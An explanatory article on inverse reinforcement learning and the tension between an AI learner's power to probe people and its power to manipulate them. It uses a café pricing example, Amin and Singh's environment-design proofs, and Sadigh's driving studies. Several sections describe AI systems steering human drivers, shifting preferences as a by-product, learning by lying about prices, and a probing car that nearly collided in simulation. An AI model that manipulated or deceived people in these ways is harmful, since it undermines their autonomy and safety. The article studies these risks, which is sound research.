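# The tension between an AI's influence over people and how learnable their values are

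## Why watching people leaves their values uncertain

Value learning is the part of AI alignment research that studies how an AI system could work out what people want, so that it can act on it. People can seldom write their values down in full, so most methods start from evidence such as what someone buys, how they drive, or which of two answers they prefer. But many different sets of values would have led a person to the same behavior, and a system that only watches cannot tell which set the person holds. A system that can change what people face, by altering a price or the options on offer, can learn more, because people with different values who acted alike before may now act differently from one another. These changes also alter what people do, and perhaps what they want, so whoever controls them could use them to influence people rather than to learn their values.

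### What behaviour reveals about a reward function

Researchers usually represent a person's values by a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a score. If someone who visits the same café every morning values a cup of tea at 5.5 and a cup of coffee at 3, those two numbers are their reward function. The environment is the rest of the situation, including what the menu offers, what each drink costs, and what follows from an order. Amin and Singh (2016) use "environment" in this sense in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, to mean a decision problem minus its reward function.

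Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour, assumes that it serves some reward function more or less well, and tries to recover that function. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) set out the problem and its main difficulty. A large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal, which the paper calls degeneracy.

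In the café example, the drinker orders tea when tea and coffee cost the same. Scores of 5.5 for tea and 3 for coffee would explain the order, but so would 3.1 and 3, or 100 and 3. The choice shows only that tea scores higher than coffee. Watching another thousand mornings at the same prices would add nothing, since a drinker with any of those scores would order tea every time. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the general point that several reward functions typically remain consistent with the data even when the data are infinite. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call these reward functions the feasible set, and they warn that a system may pick the wrong one and then fail at the task it needed the reward for.

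A reward function is identifiable when the data rule out every other reward function that differs from it in a relevant way. Someone who scores tea at 105.5 and coffee at 103 makes the same choice as our drinker at any prices, so the difference between them is irrelevant. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) treats such differences as a matter of representation. The difference between a gap of 0.1 and a gap of 2.5 is relevant because it affects what people buy. If tea costs 1 more than coffee, a drinker with a gap of 0.1 buys coffee, while one with a gap of 2.5 still buys tea. A café owner thinking of raising the price of tea would want to know which gap is correct.

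All of this depends on an assumption about how values turn into choices or answers, which researchers call a preference model. The café example uses the simplest one, that the drinker always orders whichever drink is worth more to them after subtracting its price. If the drinker orders tea out of habit or because they misread the menu, the learner will wrongly conclude that they prefer it. Even a correct model may not be enough. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies people who do not discount future rewards at a constant rate. Their behaviour generally provides too little information about their reward function to determine which course of action would be best.

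### Three surcharges on tea

Suppose the learner can now set the price of tea, and starts out knowing that the gap is between 0 and 8, in the same units as the prices. The drinker will pay a surcharge on tea if it is smaller than the gap, and will otherwise take coffee. Each choice therefore shows whether the gap is bigger than the surcharge, and the learner can narrow the range efficiently by setting each surcharge at the midpoint of what remains.

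The learner first adds 4 to the price of tea. The drinker takes coffee, so the gap is below 4. The learner then adds 2 instead, and the drinker takes tea, so the gap is above 2. When the learner adds 3, the drinker takes coffee, so the gap is between 2 and 3. The true gap is 2.5.

| Trial | Surcharge on tea | Choice | Learner's range for the gap | True gap afterwards, tastes steady | True gap afterwards, tastes shifting |
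|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | none | tea | 0 to 8 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 4 | coffee | 0 to 4 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 2 | tea | 2 to 4 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 3 | coffee | 2 to 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

These surcharges are probes, changes that the learner picks because people with different values would react to them differently. Without them, the drinker would have had tea on all three mornings. Instead, the drinker switched to coffee twice and paid more for tea once, which reduced the total value of the three mornings from 16.5 to 9.5 in the drinker's own units. A better sequence of prices could have reduced this loss but not eliminated it, because the learner can find an upper limit on the gap between tea and coffee only by setting a surcharge that exceeds it, and the drinker then switches to coffee.

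The last column of the table repeats the experiment, except that each coffee slightly increases the drinker's taste for coffee and reduces the gap by 0.4. The drinker chooses coffee at the first surcharge, and the gap falls to 2.1. That still exceeds 2, so the drinker chooses tea at the second. The drinker chooses coffee again at the third, and the gap falls to 1.7. The choices are the same as before, so the learner arrives at the same estimate, 2 to 3, which was correct when the drinker arrived on the first morning but is wrong by the end of the third.

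A fourth trial could expose the error. If the learner went back to a surcharge of 2, the drinker who had paid it on the second morning would now refuse, contradicting the earlier answer. But the trial would also change the drinker further, because they would have another coffee, which takes the gap down to 1.3.

The figure of 0.4 is made up, and experiments would have to settle whether choosing a thing makes people like it more. But the arithmetic shows that consistent answers don't prove the person giving them has stayed the same.

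### Four things a learner can change

A learner that influences people can affect several things at once, and much of the confusion in this area comes from failing to distinguish them.

The surcharge changed the drinker's options and situation. Tea became more expensive, so the drinker sensibly ordered coffee, while liking tea as much as before. Influence can also work by changing the drinker's information. Someone who still prefers fresh tea would also order coffee after reading a notice that today's tea has been in the urn since yesterday, whether or not the notice is true.

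The third target is the way people express their values. A learner might drop the surcharges and simply ask, but the same drinker can give different answers to "Which do you enjoy more?" and "Which would you order again?" In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) deliberately tried to change how people turn a reward function into stated preferences, so that the answers would match what the algorithm assumes, without changing the reward function itself. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains AI systems on people's judgements of which behaviour is better.)

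Finally, the values themselves can change. When the gap fell from 2.5 to 1.7, the drinker had a preference shift, which is a change in what a person wants rather than in what they choose or say.

An observer can't easily tell the four apart. "Coffee" in the order book could reflect a surcharge, a notice about the urn or a new taste, and "coffee" on a questionnaire could come from the wording. The four also affect one another. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes preference change as an externality of behaviour change. A recommender system, the software that picks what an app shows next, is designed to change what people click on, and their tastes change as a by-product. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) adds that an AI system may represent people in a way that doesn't separate their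 beliefs from their preferences. A rule that lets a system inform people but forbids it to change what they want assumes that someone can separate the two.

### Influence, persuasion, coercion and manipulation

Influence, the broadest of these terms, covers any effect a system has on what a person does, believes or values, good or bad. A surcharge and an accurate weather forecast both count. Persuasion is influence through messages that aim to change a belief or a course of action. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats rational persuasion as a distinct kind of persuasion. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons, and it succeeds only if they survive the person's own scrutiny.

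Coercion changes a person's options. Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* defines it as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off unless they comply, so identifying one requires a point of comparison. The philosopher Robert Nozick called this the baseline, and noted that it could be either what would normally happen or what morally ought to happen. If tea and coffee normally cost the same, a surcharge of 4 on tea penalises tea drinkers, but if tea has always cost 4 more, equal prices benefit them. Few people would call either case coercion, since coffee at the old price is a bearable alternative, but the choice of baseline still determines whether the learner took something away or gave something.

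Manipulation, in the sense most useful for judging a learner, is influence that works by undermining a person's reasoning, information or autonomy. There is no agreed definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) groups the rival accounts by mechanism, and each account has awkward cases. Requiring manipulation to bypass reason altogether excludes almost everything short of hypnosis, while counting any non-rational influence includes graphic smoking warnings and dressing up for an interview. Accounts based on trickery cover the false notice about the urn but not nagging or emotional blackmail, which need not mislead anybody. Accounts based on pressure cover nagging, but most of their defenders do not claim that they cover all manipulation. Some philosophers conclude that the word names a cluster of features and that no definition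 will capture it.

Writers on AI have taken up these disputes and added others. Carroll and colleagues find that definitions depend on whether training rewards the system for changing people, whether the system plans to do so, whether people are unaware of it, and whether it harms them.

Covertness looks like the most promising test for manipulation, and Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. On their view, someone who knows about the influence and agrees to it is being persuaded, and someone who knows and does not agree is being coerced. But a guilt trip is usually quite open, as *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) objects, and calling it coercion seems too strong. If the test doesn't require intent, a system that hits on a harmful trick once, while trying things at random, counts as a manipulator. But requiring intent means someone has to measure it in a machine,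 and nobody agrees on how to do that.

The dispute over harm matters in practice because a test of the process and a test of the outcome can give different results for the same system. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), on robots that adapt to their users, judges influence by whose interests it serves. Akbulut and colleagues read Article 5 of the EU's AI Act as banning certain manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, but they themselves count an attack on someone's reasoning as a harm regardless of its effects. In their experiments with 10,101 participants, how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much people changed their beliefs or behaviour.

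Identifying a harmful preference shift also requires a baseline to compare it with. A better baseline than the person's initial preferences is the course those preferences would have taken without the influence, because people change anyway, often for the better. The drinker, for example, might have drifted towards coffee over the winter without any surcharges. But Carroll and colleagues ask what the absence of influence means for a recommender system. It could mean random recommendations, a competitor's product or no platform, and each gives a different baseline.

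By Joseph Raz's standard, the surcharges are not manipulation, at least while the drinker's tastes hold steady. Raz, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, held that manipulation leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". The surcharges change the options, and the drinker still reasons well about them. They are harder to clear on accounts that look for hidden intentions, because the drinker can see the price but not that it is a test of their preferences. The learner has some reason to hide this, since people who know they are being tested may choose differently.

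### A weak claim and a strong one

Two claims about learning and influence are easy to confuse. The weaker claim is that some values can be learned only by intervening, that is, by changing someone's options, situation, information or outcomes. The stronger claim is that any power that is enough to learn people's values is also enough to manipulate them.

The weak form has mathematical support. Amin and Singh proved that a learner can recover someone's reward function as fully as theory allows if it can choose the environments in which it observes them, but not if it is limited to a single fixed environment. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies people whose biases distort how they perceive results. It proves that an observer of actions alone cannot detect one kind of bias, and that staged failures can reveal another kind. Because these are different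 biases, the two proofs together do not show a case where watching fails and intervening succeeds.

The word "only" in the weak form is open to challenge, because the learner needs variation and the world sometimes supplies it. If the café's supplier raises the price of tea by 3 one week, an onlooker learns the same thing as from the third surcharge. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gives a formal counterpart, showing that in one family of control problems, watching two agents who share a reward function but differ in how heavily they discount the future identifies that function up to a constant. But an onlooker can't control natural variation. Prices may never reach the range that matters, or they may rise in a cold week when everyone wants tea more, and two people with exactly the same values are hard to find.

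Whether the strong form is true depends heavily on what manipulation means. Carroll and colleagues report that some researchers count all intentional influence as manipulative. In that case every probe is manipulation and the strong form is true almost by definition, but a tutoring program that orders exercises to help a student learn is manipulative too. If manipulation means only influence that undermines reasoning, information or autonomy, the strong form is a substantive claim that could be false. The café with steady tastes looks like a counterexample, because a learner that can set the price of tea can find out the gap and decide which drink gets sold, but it cannot deceive the drinker or cloud their judgement. The café with shifting tastes is less clear, because the same prices gradually change the preferences that the learner set out to measure.

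A related worry concerns what a learner knows afterwards more than how it found out. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours personal models but grants that a system that understands someone's values, biases and emotional weak points could write the message most likely to move them. That danger would remain even if the system had learned everything by watching. Manipulation does not require such knowledge, however, since a language model can pick up manipulative habits by imitating text from the internet without having identified anyone's values. The strong form of the claim is therefore only that the power to learn values brings the power to manipulate, not the reverse, and a single learner with the first power but not the second would refute it.

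## Learning a reward function by choosing the environment

Amin and Singh give the clearest proof that a learner can learn things about a person's reward function by intervening that it could not learn by watching alone. Their learner designs a series of environments and observes the person in each one. The proof sets out everything the learner must control, so it also helps us judge whether a learner with that much control could manipulate people.

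### What one environment leaves open

Suppose a person can be in any of d states, and R lists the reward for each. In every state the person picks an action, and the environment fixes the probabilities of where they end up next. Write P for the table of those probabilities when the person behaves as the learner has observed, and Pₐ for the table when they take action a instead. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. Ng and Russell showed that the observed behaviour is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

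(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The term (I − γP)⁻¹R equals R + γPR + γ²P²R + …, the total discounted reward the person can expect from each state if they keep behaving as observed. Multiplying it by P gives the expected value of the next state under the observed action, and multiplying it by Pₐ gives the expected value under action a. The condition therefore holds when the person could not gain, in any state, by trying a different action once and then returning to their usual behaviour.

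The learner knows everything in this condition except R, so the condition is a set of linear inequalities in R. Each inequality rules out all the reward functions on one side of a plane in the space of possible reward functions. The remaining reward functions form a solid region, and all of them explain the behaviour perfectly.

Amin and Singh illustrate this with an agent in a grid that always takes the shortest route to a square x. This could be because x is the only square with any reward, or because a second square, y, has a smaller reward that the agent collects only when y lies on a shortest route to x. Both explanations fit the agent's behavior in the first maze, but moving the walls distinguishes them. The agent's behavior in a second maze shows that y is worth something, and its behavior in a third shows that it settles for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

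### Differences that never affect behaviour

Some ambiguity remains no matter how many mazes we use. As in the café, adding a constant c to every reward changes no choice, here because every course of action gains the same total, c/(1 − γ). Doubling every reward doubles the difference in total reward between any two courses of action but doesn't change which total is larger. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability, and they remove it by convention, rescaling every reward function so that the worst state scores 0 and the best scores 1. The rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) become (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). They prove that two reward functions lead to the same optimal behaviour in every environment if and only if they match after this rescaling. They reserve the term experimental unidentifiability for reward functions that lead to the same behaviour in the environments observed so far but would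 lead to different behaviour in some other environment.

No experiment can rule out that a person values all states equally, because such a person may behave in any way, including exactly like someone with strong preferences. Amin and Singh therefore let the learner give any answer when the person is indifferent, and require the right answer otherwise.

The argument about constants holds only if the process never ends. If the person could stop early, a constant bonus would be a reason to keep going. Representational differences, which Amin and Singh call superficial, also matter when a learner has to do more than predict one person. A learner that has to choose between two people's interests needs to know whose loss is greater, and it cannot learn this from two reward functions that each run from 0 to 1.

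### Recovering a reward with unlimited control

Amin and Singh first let the learner decide where every action leads. The learner can make any state inescapable or connect any two states directly, and it needs only two actions.

The procedure first finds the best state by pairing up the states. In each pair, one action keeps the person where they are and the other moves them to the paired state. If the person would stay in the first state and would move to it from the second, they value the first at least as much as the second. One environment can hold all the pairs, so each environment halves the number of candidates, and about log₂ d environments are enough to find the best of d states. A similar process of elimination finds the worst state.

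The learner then makes the best and worst states inescapable. In every other state, it offers a choice between staying there permanently and taking a gamble that leads to the best state with probability p and to the worst state otherwise. On the scale from 0 to 1, the gamble is worth p, so the choice shows whether the state is worth more or less than p. If a state is worth 0.7, for example, the person refuses the gamble at p = 0.5, accepts it at 0.75 and refuses it at 0.625, which places the state's value between 0.625 and 0.75. This is the same halving search as in the café example, with probabilities instead of prices, and the learner can run it for all the states at once.

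The number of environments therefore grows in proportion to log(d/ε), where ε is the error the learner tolerates. With 1,024 states and an error of 0.01, the learner needs ten environments to find the best state, ten to find the worst and seven to estimate the rewards of the others. Doubling the number of states would add only two environments.

The total of 27 is small partly because Amin and Singh assume that each observation shows the learner what the person would do in every state. Each of the last seven environments therefore supplies 1,022 answers. Someone actually living through one of those environments would supply only one answer, because either choice permanently determines what happens to them.

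*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies a person who brings the same lasting values to every task, such as courtesy to other drivers, while each task adds its own reward, such as one for completing a parallel park. If the learner can set the task rewards, it can offer a choice in every state between staying and moving to a reference state, then adjust a bonus or penalty until the person is on the point of switching. This is the tea surcharge applied to every state at once. Learning the values to within an error of ε takes on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations, regardless of the number of states. Because the bonuses have a known size, they also fix the scale of the person's values, leaving only an additive constant unknown.

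### Choosing from a fixed menu

Amin and Singh think it unrealistic for a learner to have such complete control over someone's environment. They also study a learner that can only choose from a fixed set of environments, and propose a greedy rule for choosing. For each environment, the learner calculates how much of the remaining block of reward functions it is guaranteed to eliminate, whatever the person does. It then picks the environment with the largest guaranteed reduction.

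The greedy rule looks only one step ahead, but it does nearly as well as careful planning because an experiment never eliminates more late in a sequence than it would have earlier. If the best plan can guarantee some reduction in volume with n experiments, the greedy rule comes within ε of that reduction using n × ln(V/ε) experiments, where V is an upper limit on the starting volume and ε is now a margin of volume.

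Amin and Singh tested an approximate version on simulated agents in a 10-by-10 grid. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing, and the learner chose where to build walls. They measured error as the learner's largest mistake about any square's value. The best method that used a single maze had an error above 5. After 25 mazes, the greedy learner's error averaged 0.27, while the better of two learners that picked mazes at random averaged 0.97 and seemed to have stopped improving. An error of 0.97 is about what a learner would get by judging one of the squares worth 1 to be worth nothing.

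*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) targets the uncertainty that would lead to bad decisions, whereas cutting volume gives equal weight to removing any uncertainty, even about squares that nobody would ever visit. The learner holds a probability distribution over reward functions. For each environment, it finds the behaviour that would lose least on average under that distribution. It then picks the environment where this behaviour loses most on average.

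In the maze experiment, an expert heads for the nearest of three goals while avoiding lava, and the learner moves the obstacles. After three mazes, with two demonstrations in each, the learner had located all three goals and most or all of the lava. A learner that watched the same maze three times found only the nearest goal, and one that used random mazes also missed some.

Their harder tests had mixed results. In four simulated control tasks, the researchers gave each learner 50 demonstrations, trained a new agent on the learned reward, and scored it in environments the expert had never faced, on a scale from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for expert performance. Chosen environments beat random ones by 71 to 53 in a continuous maze and by 69 to 53 for a swimming robot. For a hopping robot and a running robot, random environments scored slightly higher, but the differences were within the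 noise. For these two legged robots, several random environments were clearly better than a single environment, so having variety mattered more than choosing the environments well. In the maze, random variety barely helped.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) prove guarantees that the earlier design method lacked. Their learner starts by cycling through a fixed set of environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward it knows least. They prove that, for every environment in the set, the loss from acting on the learned reward shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. For an environment outside the set, there can be a further loss that no amount of data removes, because it depends on aspects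 of the reward that no environment in the set reveals.

In a test with 100 mazes, a version of the learner that skipped the initial cycling did as well after 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn did after 100. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert who can't reach any goal wanders evenly, so the learner can infer that all the accessible squares are worth the same. But these mazes waste the time of the person in them. A rule that maximises information doesn't account for people's frustration unless someone adds a penalty for it.

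### Variation that nobody chose

A learner may not need to choose environments if the world supplies enough different ones. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* works out how much difference is enough, for agents that take better actions more often but do not always take the best one. Let π(a|s) be how often the agent takes action a in state s, and let λ measure how random its choices are. Then for any function v that assigns a value to each state, the reward

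f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state)

produces exactly the observed behaviour. With 10 states and 5 actions there are 50 rewards to find. The observed frequencies supply only 40 independent numbers, because the five in each state must add up to 1. The missing 10 are the values of v.

Behaviour in a single environment may not reveal a person's reward function, because it mixes what they enjoy now with what they expect later. A student who attends every lecture may like lectures or may only want the degree. Observing a second student with the same tastes but less patience would help separate the two, since someone who cares little about the future will skip lectures that are only a means to a degree. A second discount factor or set of transition probabilities adds 10 unknown values but 50 equations, which is usually enough to determine the reward up to a constant.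 In a simulation with a discount factor of 0.95, the learned reward reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly but was still wrong. Adding behaviour at a discount factor of 0.25 cut the error by about a factor of ten.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues turned this into a test that a learner can run before it watches anyone, in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The learner arranges the two environments' transition probabilities and discount factors in a matrix and computes its rank, the number of independent equations it contains. The reward function can be recovered up to a constant if and only if the rank is one less than twice the number of states. They tried 100 pairs of randomly generated environments, and all of them passed.

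Real environments reveal less. Rolland and colleagues also prove that if part of the situation changes regardless of what anyone does, observing any number of people in any number of such environments will not reveal the full reward. For example, someone may love sunshine, but if nothing they do affects the weather, that love adds the same amount to the value of all their options and so never affects their choices.

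Failing to identify the reward may not matter for prediction. In a grid with changing winds, behaviour under four wind patterns was enough to work out the best behaviour under any other pattern, although the reward stayed unidentified. But it would matter a great deal if a system gained control over something people had never been able to affect, because the system could not infer from their past choices how much they would mind changes to it.

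Rolland and colleagues suggest that one person in a changing environment could replace several people, provided that the person adapts and their rewards stay fixed. This is the most favourable case for learning without controlling the environment. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies a less favourable one, in which the learner doesn't choose its tasks. The learner proposes what to do, and the person gives a demonstration only when the proposal is clearly worse than their own choice. The learner keeps a region of possible values, acts on its centre, and cuts the region through the centre after every mistake. The number of mistakes is at most on the order of d² log(d/ε), even if an adversary picks the tasks. But the learner may never learn the person's values, because if the same task keeps coming up, it can keep copying the first demonstration. Natural variation can therefore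 be enough for a learner to become useful in familiar situations without learning what the person would want in new ones.

A learner can also replace variation with an assumption. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a learner can recover the reward function exactly if it already knows a way of behaving that has an expected reward of zero in every state. In the café, this might mean knowing that leaving without a drink has a reward of exactly zero. The accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of that knowledge.

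### What the learner could do with its control

Amin and Singh's unlimited learner has enough power to coerce anyone. It can trap people in the state they like least, and it does so whenever someone accepts one of its gambles and loses. But, as in the café example where tastes are steady, it never has to mislead anyone or impair their judgement.

Deception could still be an easy substitute for control, because the learner needs to know only which environment the person believes they are in. A café owner who announces a surcharge of 4 on tea, then drops it once the drinker has ordered, learns as much as one who really charges it. A learner that can create only a few environments could therefore add more by lying, at least until people stopped believing it.

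The theorems can't show whether the power to learn someone's values always brings the power to manipulate them, because they assume a person whose values never change and whose reasoning never fails. Little except false information could manipulate such a person. Real people can be manipulated in more ways, and the same techniques can be used to find their weaknesses. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) chooses environments by how much they are expected to reduce uncertainty about the hidden parameters of someone's decision-making. The calculation is the same whether a parameter describes a taste or a lapse in reasoning.

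Limiting the menu of environments reduces both the learner's power and its knowledge, but the lost knowledge may not matter much. Suppose a café owner may never add more than 2 to the price of tea. The owner can't distinguish a drinker who values tea 2.5 more than coffee from one who values it 7 more. This makes no difference while the cap lasts, since both drinkers buy tea at every price the owner may charge. The result of Villin and colleagues is similar, with a permanent loss only outside the menu. So the knowledge lost by limiting experiments matters little if the same limit applies to whatever the learner does afterwards. It matters much more if someone later lifts the limit, or asks the learner for advice about situations it was never allowed to create.

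### Mistakes and changing values

Amin and Singh's search cannot recover from a mistaken answer. If the person whose state is worth 0.7 accepts the first gamble by accident, the learner concludes that the state is worth less than 0.5 and never tests a higher value again. Its estimate ends up just under 0.5, even if the person answers every later question correctly.

Models that allow for some randomness in a person's choices are less easily misled by mistakes, but they need an accurate estimate of how much randomness to allow for. A learner that assumes a careless person is careful will interpret their inconsistent choices as near-indifference between the options. Villin and colleagues show that when the expert departs from the assumed model, their guarantees still hold with an additional error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal. A bias that pushes every choice in the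 same direction is harder to handle and may require experiments designed to expose it, such as staged failures.

Changes in values are sometimes easier to catch than mistakes. Two environments with 10 states and 5 actions give 50 equations for 20 unknowns, so if the person's rewards changed between the two, usually no reward function will fit both, and the learner can tell that something is wrong. The learner gets no such warning from a halving search, because each question splits what remains of the range and any sequence of answers fits some fixed reward, as happened with the drinker whose tastes shifted. The design that needs the fewest questions is therefore least able to detect that the questions are changing the person. Repeating an earlier question to check for such changes is hardest in live interactions such as traffic, where the learner can't put everyone back where they were.

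## A car that probes and steers other drivers

A driver can change the situation other drivers face by moving their own car. Someone who needs to change lanes in heavy traffic may edge towards the next lane to see whether the driver there makes room. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) gave a self-driving car a way to plan such probes, which they call information-gathering actions.

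The car tries to infer the driver's internal state, φ. This could be a driving style, a goal or a preference, but in the experiments it had two values, attentive and distracted.

### How the car chooses a probe

The car holds a belief b, which gives a probability to each possible state. After every action by the driver, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

bₜ₊₁(φ) ∝ bₜ(φ) × P(u_H | x, u_R, φ)

Here x is the physical situation (positions, speeds and headings), u_R is the car's action and u_H is the driver's action. The last factor is the probability that a driver in state φ would take action u_H.

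Suppose the car assigns a probability of 0.5 to the other driver being attentive and 0.5 to the driver being distracted, and that a nudge towards the driver's lane would make 90% of attentive drivers brake but only 20% of distracted ones. The probability that the driver is attentive then rises to 0.82 if the driver brakes and falls to 0.11 if not. If the car had stayed in its lane, both kinds of driver would have carried on as before, and the probability would have remained 0.5.

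The car measures its uncertainty by the entropy of the belief, H(b) = −Σ b(φ) log b(φ), which is zero when the car is certain and highest when every state is equally likely. In the example, entropy starts at 1 bit and falls to 0.68 if the driver brakes or 0.50 if the driver doesn't. The expected information gain of the nudge is therefore about 0.4 bits, while staying in lane gains nothing.

To find the gain before acting, the car has to predict how drivers will react. Sadigh and colleagues assume that drivers know the car's plan in advance and choose the actions that maximise their reward over the next few seconds, where the reward function depends on the driver's state. To update its beliefs, the car uses a looser version of this model, in which drivers may also choose worse actions, with a probability that falls exponentially as the reward falls.

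Inverse reinforcement learning on demonstrations in a driving simulator produced a reward function for one generic driver. To represent a distracted driver, the researchers reduced the weight on avoiding collisions. This predicts roughly the right behaviour, since distracted drivers brake less, but it describes someone playing with a phone as someone who minds crashing less. That mistake is tolerable in a car deciding whether to pull out, but not in a system that uses the same reward function to decide which risks the driver would accept. No probe would correct it, because the true explanation isn't among the candidates.

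Information is not all the car cares about. Its full reward at each step is

H(bₜ) − H(bₜ₊₁) + λ × r_goal

where r_goal covers its ordinary aims, such as avoiding collisions and making progress, and λ sets how much they count. With a large λ, the car probes only when probing costs almost nothing. With λ near zero, it would probe almost regardless of the danger. An ideal planner would work out what each piece of information is worth for later decisions, but that calculation is intractable here, so the researchers rewarded information for its own sake and chose λ by experiment. The car also replans at every step, which lets it abandon a probe that is going badly.

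### Three manoeuvres and eight drivers

The optimisation produced three manoeuvres that human drivers would recognise. On a highway, the car nudges into the lane of a driver beside it. An attentive driver slows down, or speeds up if aggressive, while a distracted one may carry on and get closer. When the other driver is behind, the car brakes a little to see whether they keep their distance. At an intersection, it inches forward to see whether the other driver slows. A passive version of the car, built for comparison, updated its belief in the same way but only tried to avoid collisions, so it kept to its lane on the highway and stayed still at the intersection.

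Sadigh and colleagues tested both versions on eight people aged 21 to 26, who drove a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals. Each participant drove both while watching the road and while playing a game on a phone, and did each with both the probing car and the passive one. The researchers varied the order. The probing car's estimates were more accurate for both attentive and distracted drivers. It assigned a higher probability to "attentive" than the passive car did when drivers were attentive, and a lower one when they were distracted.

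The paper also reports that the car gave "attentive" an average probability of .66 when the driver was attentive and .34 when the driver was on the phone. These averages were meant to check that the phone game changed people's driving in a way the car's model could detect. They don't mean that the car classified 66% of drivers correctly, and they don't compare probing with watching, because each average combines both.

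This is good evidence that probing can help, but the setting was narrow. The p-values are below .0001, though they come from many readings from the same eight young drivers. Nobody could get hurt. The car had to tell apart only two states, both created by the experimenters, while ordinary drivers come in more than two kinds.

The car adapted its probes to the danger. When the driver was distracted, it moved back into its own lane, braked less sharply, or stopped at the intersection and even reversed. But probes are most dangerous when the driver is distracted, and the car begins probing before it knows whether that is the case. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, a dissertation that covers the same experiments, reports that the car's ordinary reward function did not always keep it safe. In some cases the car came dangerously close to the human's vehicle or collided with it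 in the simulator.

### Using the same predictions to steer

Earlier in 2016, the same team published a companion paper, *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues), in which the car predicts drivers' reactions in order to change what they do. The car merges in front of people to slow them down, blocks two lanes to move them into a third, and backs up slightly at an intersection to get them to cross first. The researchers specified only the effect they wanted, for example by penalising the car for the square of the driver's speed, and the optimisation produced these tactics.

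Sadigh's dissertation describes a test with ten licensed drivers in a simulator. They drove more slowly when the car was optimising to slow them, moved left or right depending on which side its objective favoured, and crossed the intersection first significantly more often when it was optimising for that. The drivers did not match the model's predictions exactly, but their behaviour changed in the intended direction.

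In both papers the car solves the same planning problem. It looks for the plan u_R that maximises

R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R))

where u_H* is the driver's best response to that plan. The papers differ mainly in what they put into the car's reward, R_R, and in how much the car already knows about the driver.

| Part of the calculation | Probing | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| What the car controls | Its own steering and acceleration | Its own steering and acceleration |
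| How it predicts the driver | Best response to the car's plan | Best response to the car's plan |
| What it assumes about the driver's reward function | One for each possible state, weighted by the belief | A single one, learned in advance |
| Ordinary aims | Avoiding collisions, making progress | Avoiding collisions, making progress |
| Added reward | Fall in the entropy of the belief | Driver's speed, lane or place in the crossing order |

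The overlap extends to the calculus. To improve a plan, the car works out how the driver's best response would shift if the plan changed slightly, and both papers use the same formula:

∂u_H*/∂u_R = −(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)⁻¹ (∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R)

R_H is the driver's reward. The right-hand factor measures how much a change in the car's plan alters what the driver would gain by acting differently. The inverted factor makes the driver's response small when they would lose a lot by departing from their current choice. If drivers ignored other cars, the right-hand factor would be zero, and the car could neither steer them nor learn anything from their reactions.

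The car can only steer a driver if it can predict their reaction, but it can only learn about them from a manoeuvre whose result it can't yet predict. If everyone braked the same way when a car cut in, the car could slow anybody down but would learn nothing about them. If a nudge slows timid drivers but makes aggressive ones speed up, the car can use it to find out which kind of driver it has met, but can't rely on it to slow a stranger. Once the car knows the kind of driver, the same nudge becomes a reliable way to influence them.

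The probe happens to measure the motive that steering depends on. In the model, attentive and distracted drivers differ only in how much weight they give to avoiding collisions, and merging in front of a driver slows them down only because they want to avoid a collision.

### Removing one use and keeping the other

Probing differs from steering mainly in its added reward for gaining information. In Sadigh's dissertation, the probing car's reward has λ multiplying the information gain instead of the ordinary aims. Setting λ to zero stops the car from seeking information, but the car can still predict how people will react to it, so deleting the added reward may not be enough to prevent unwanted influence.

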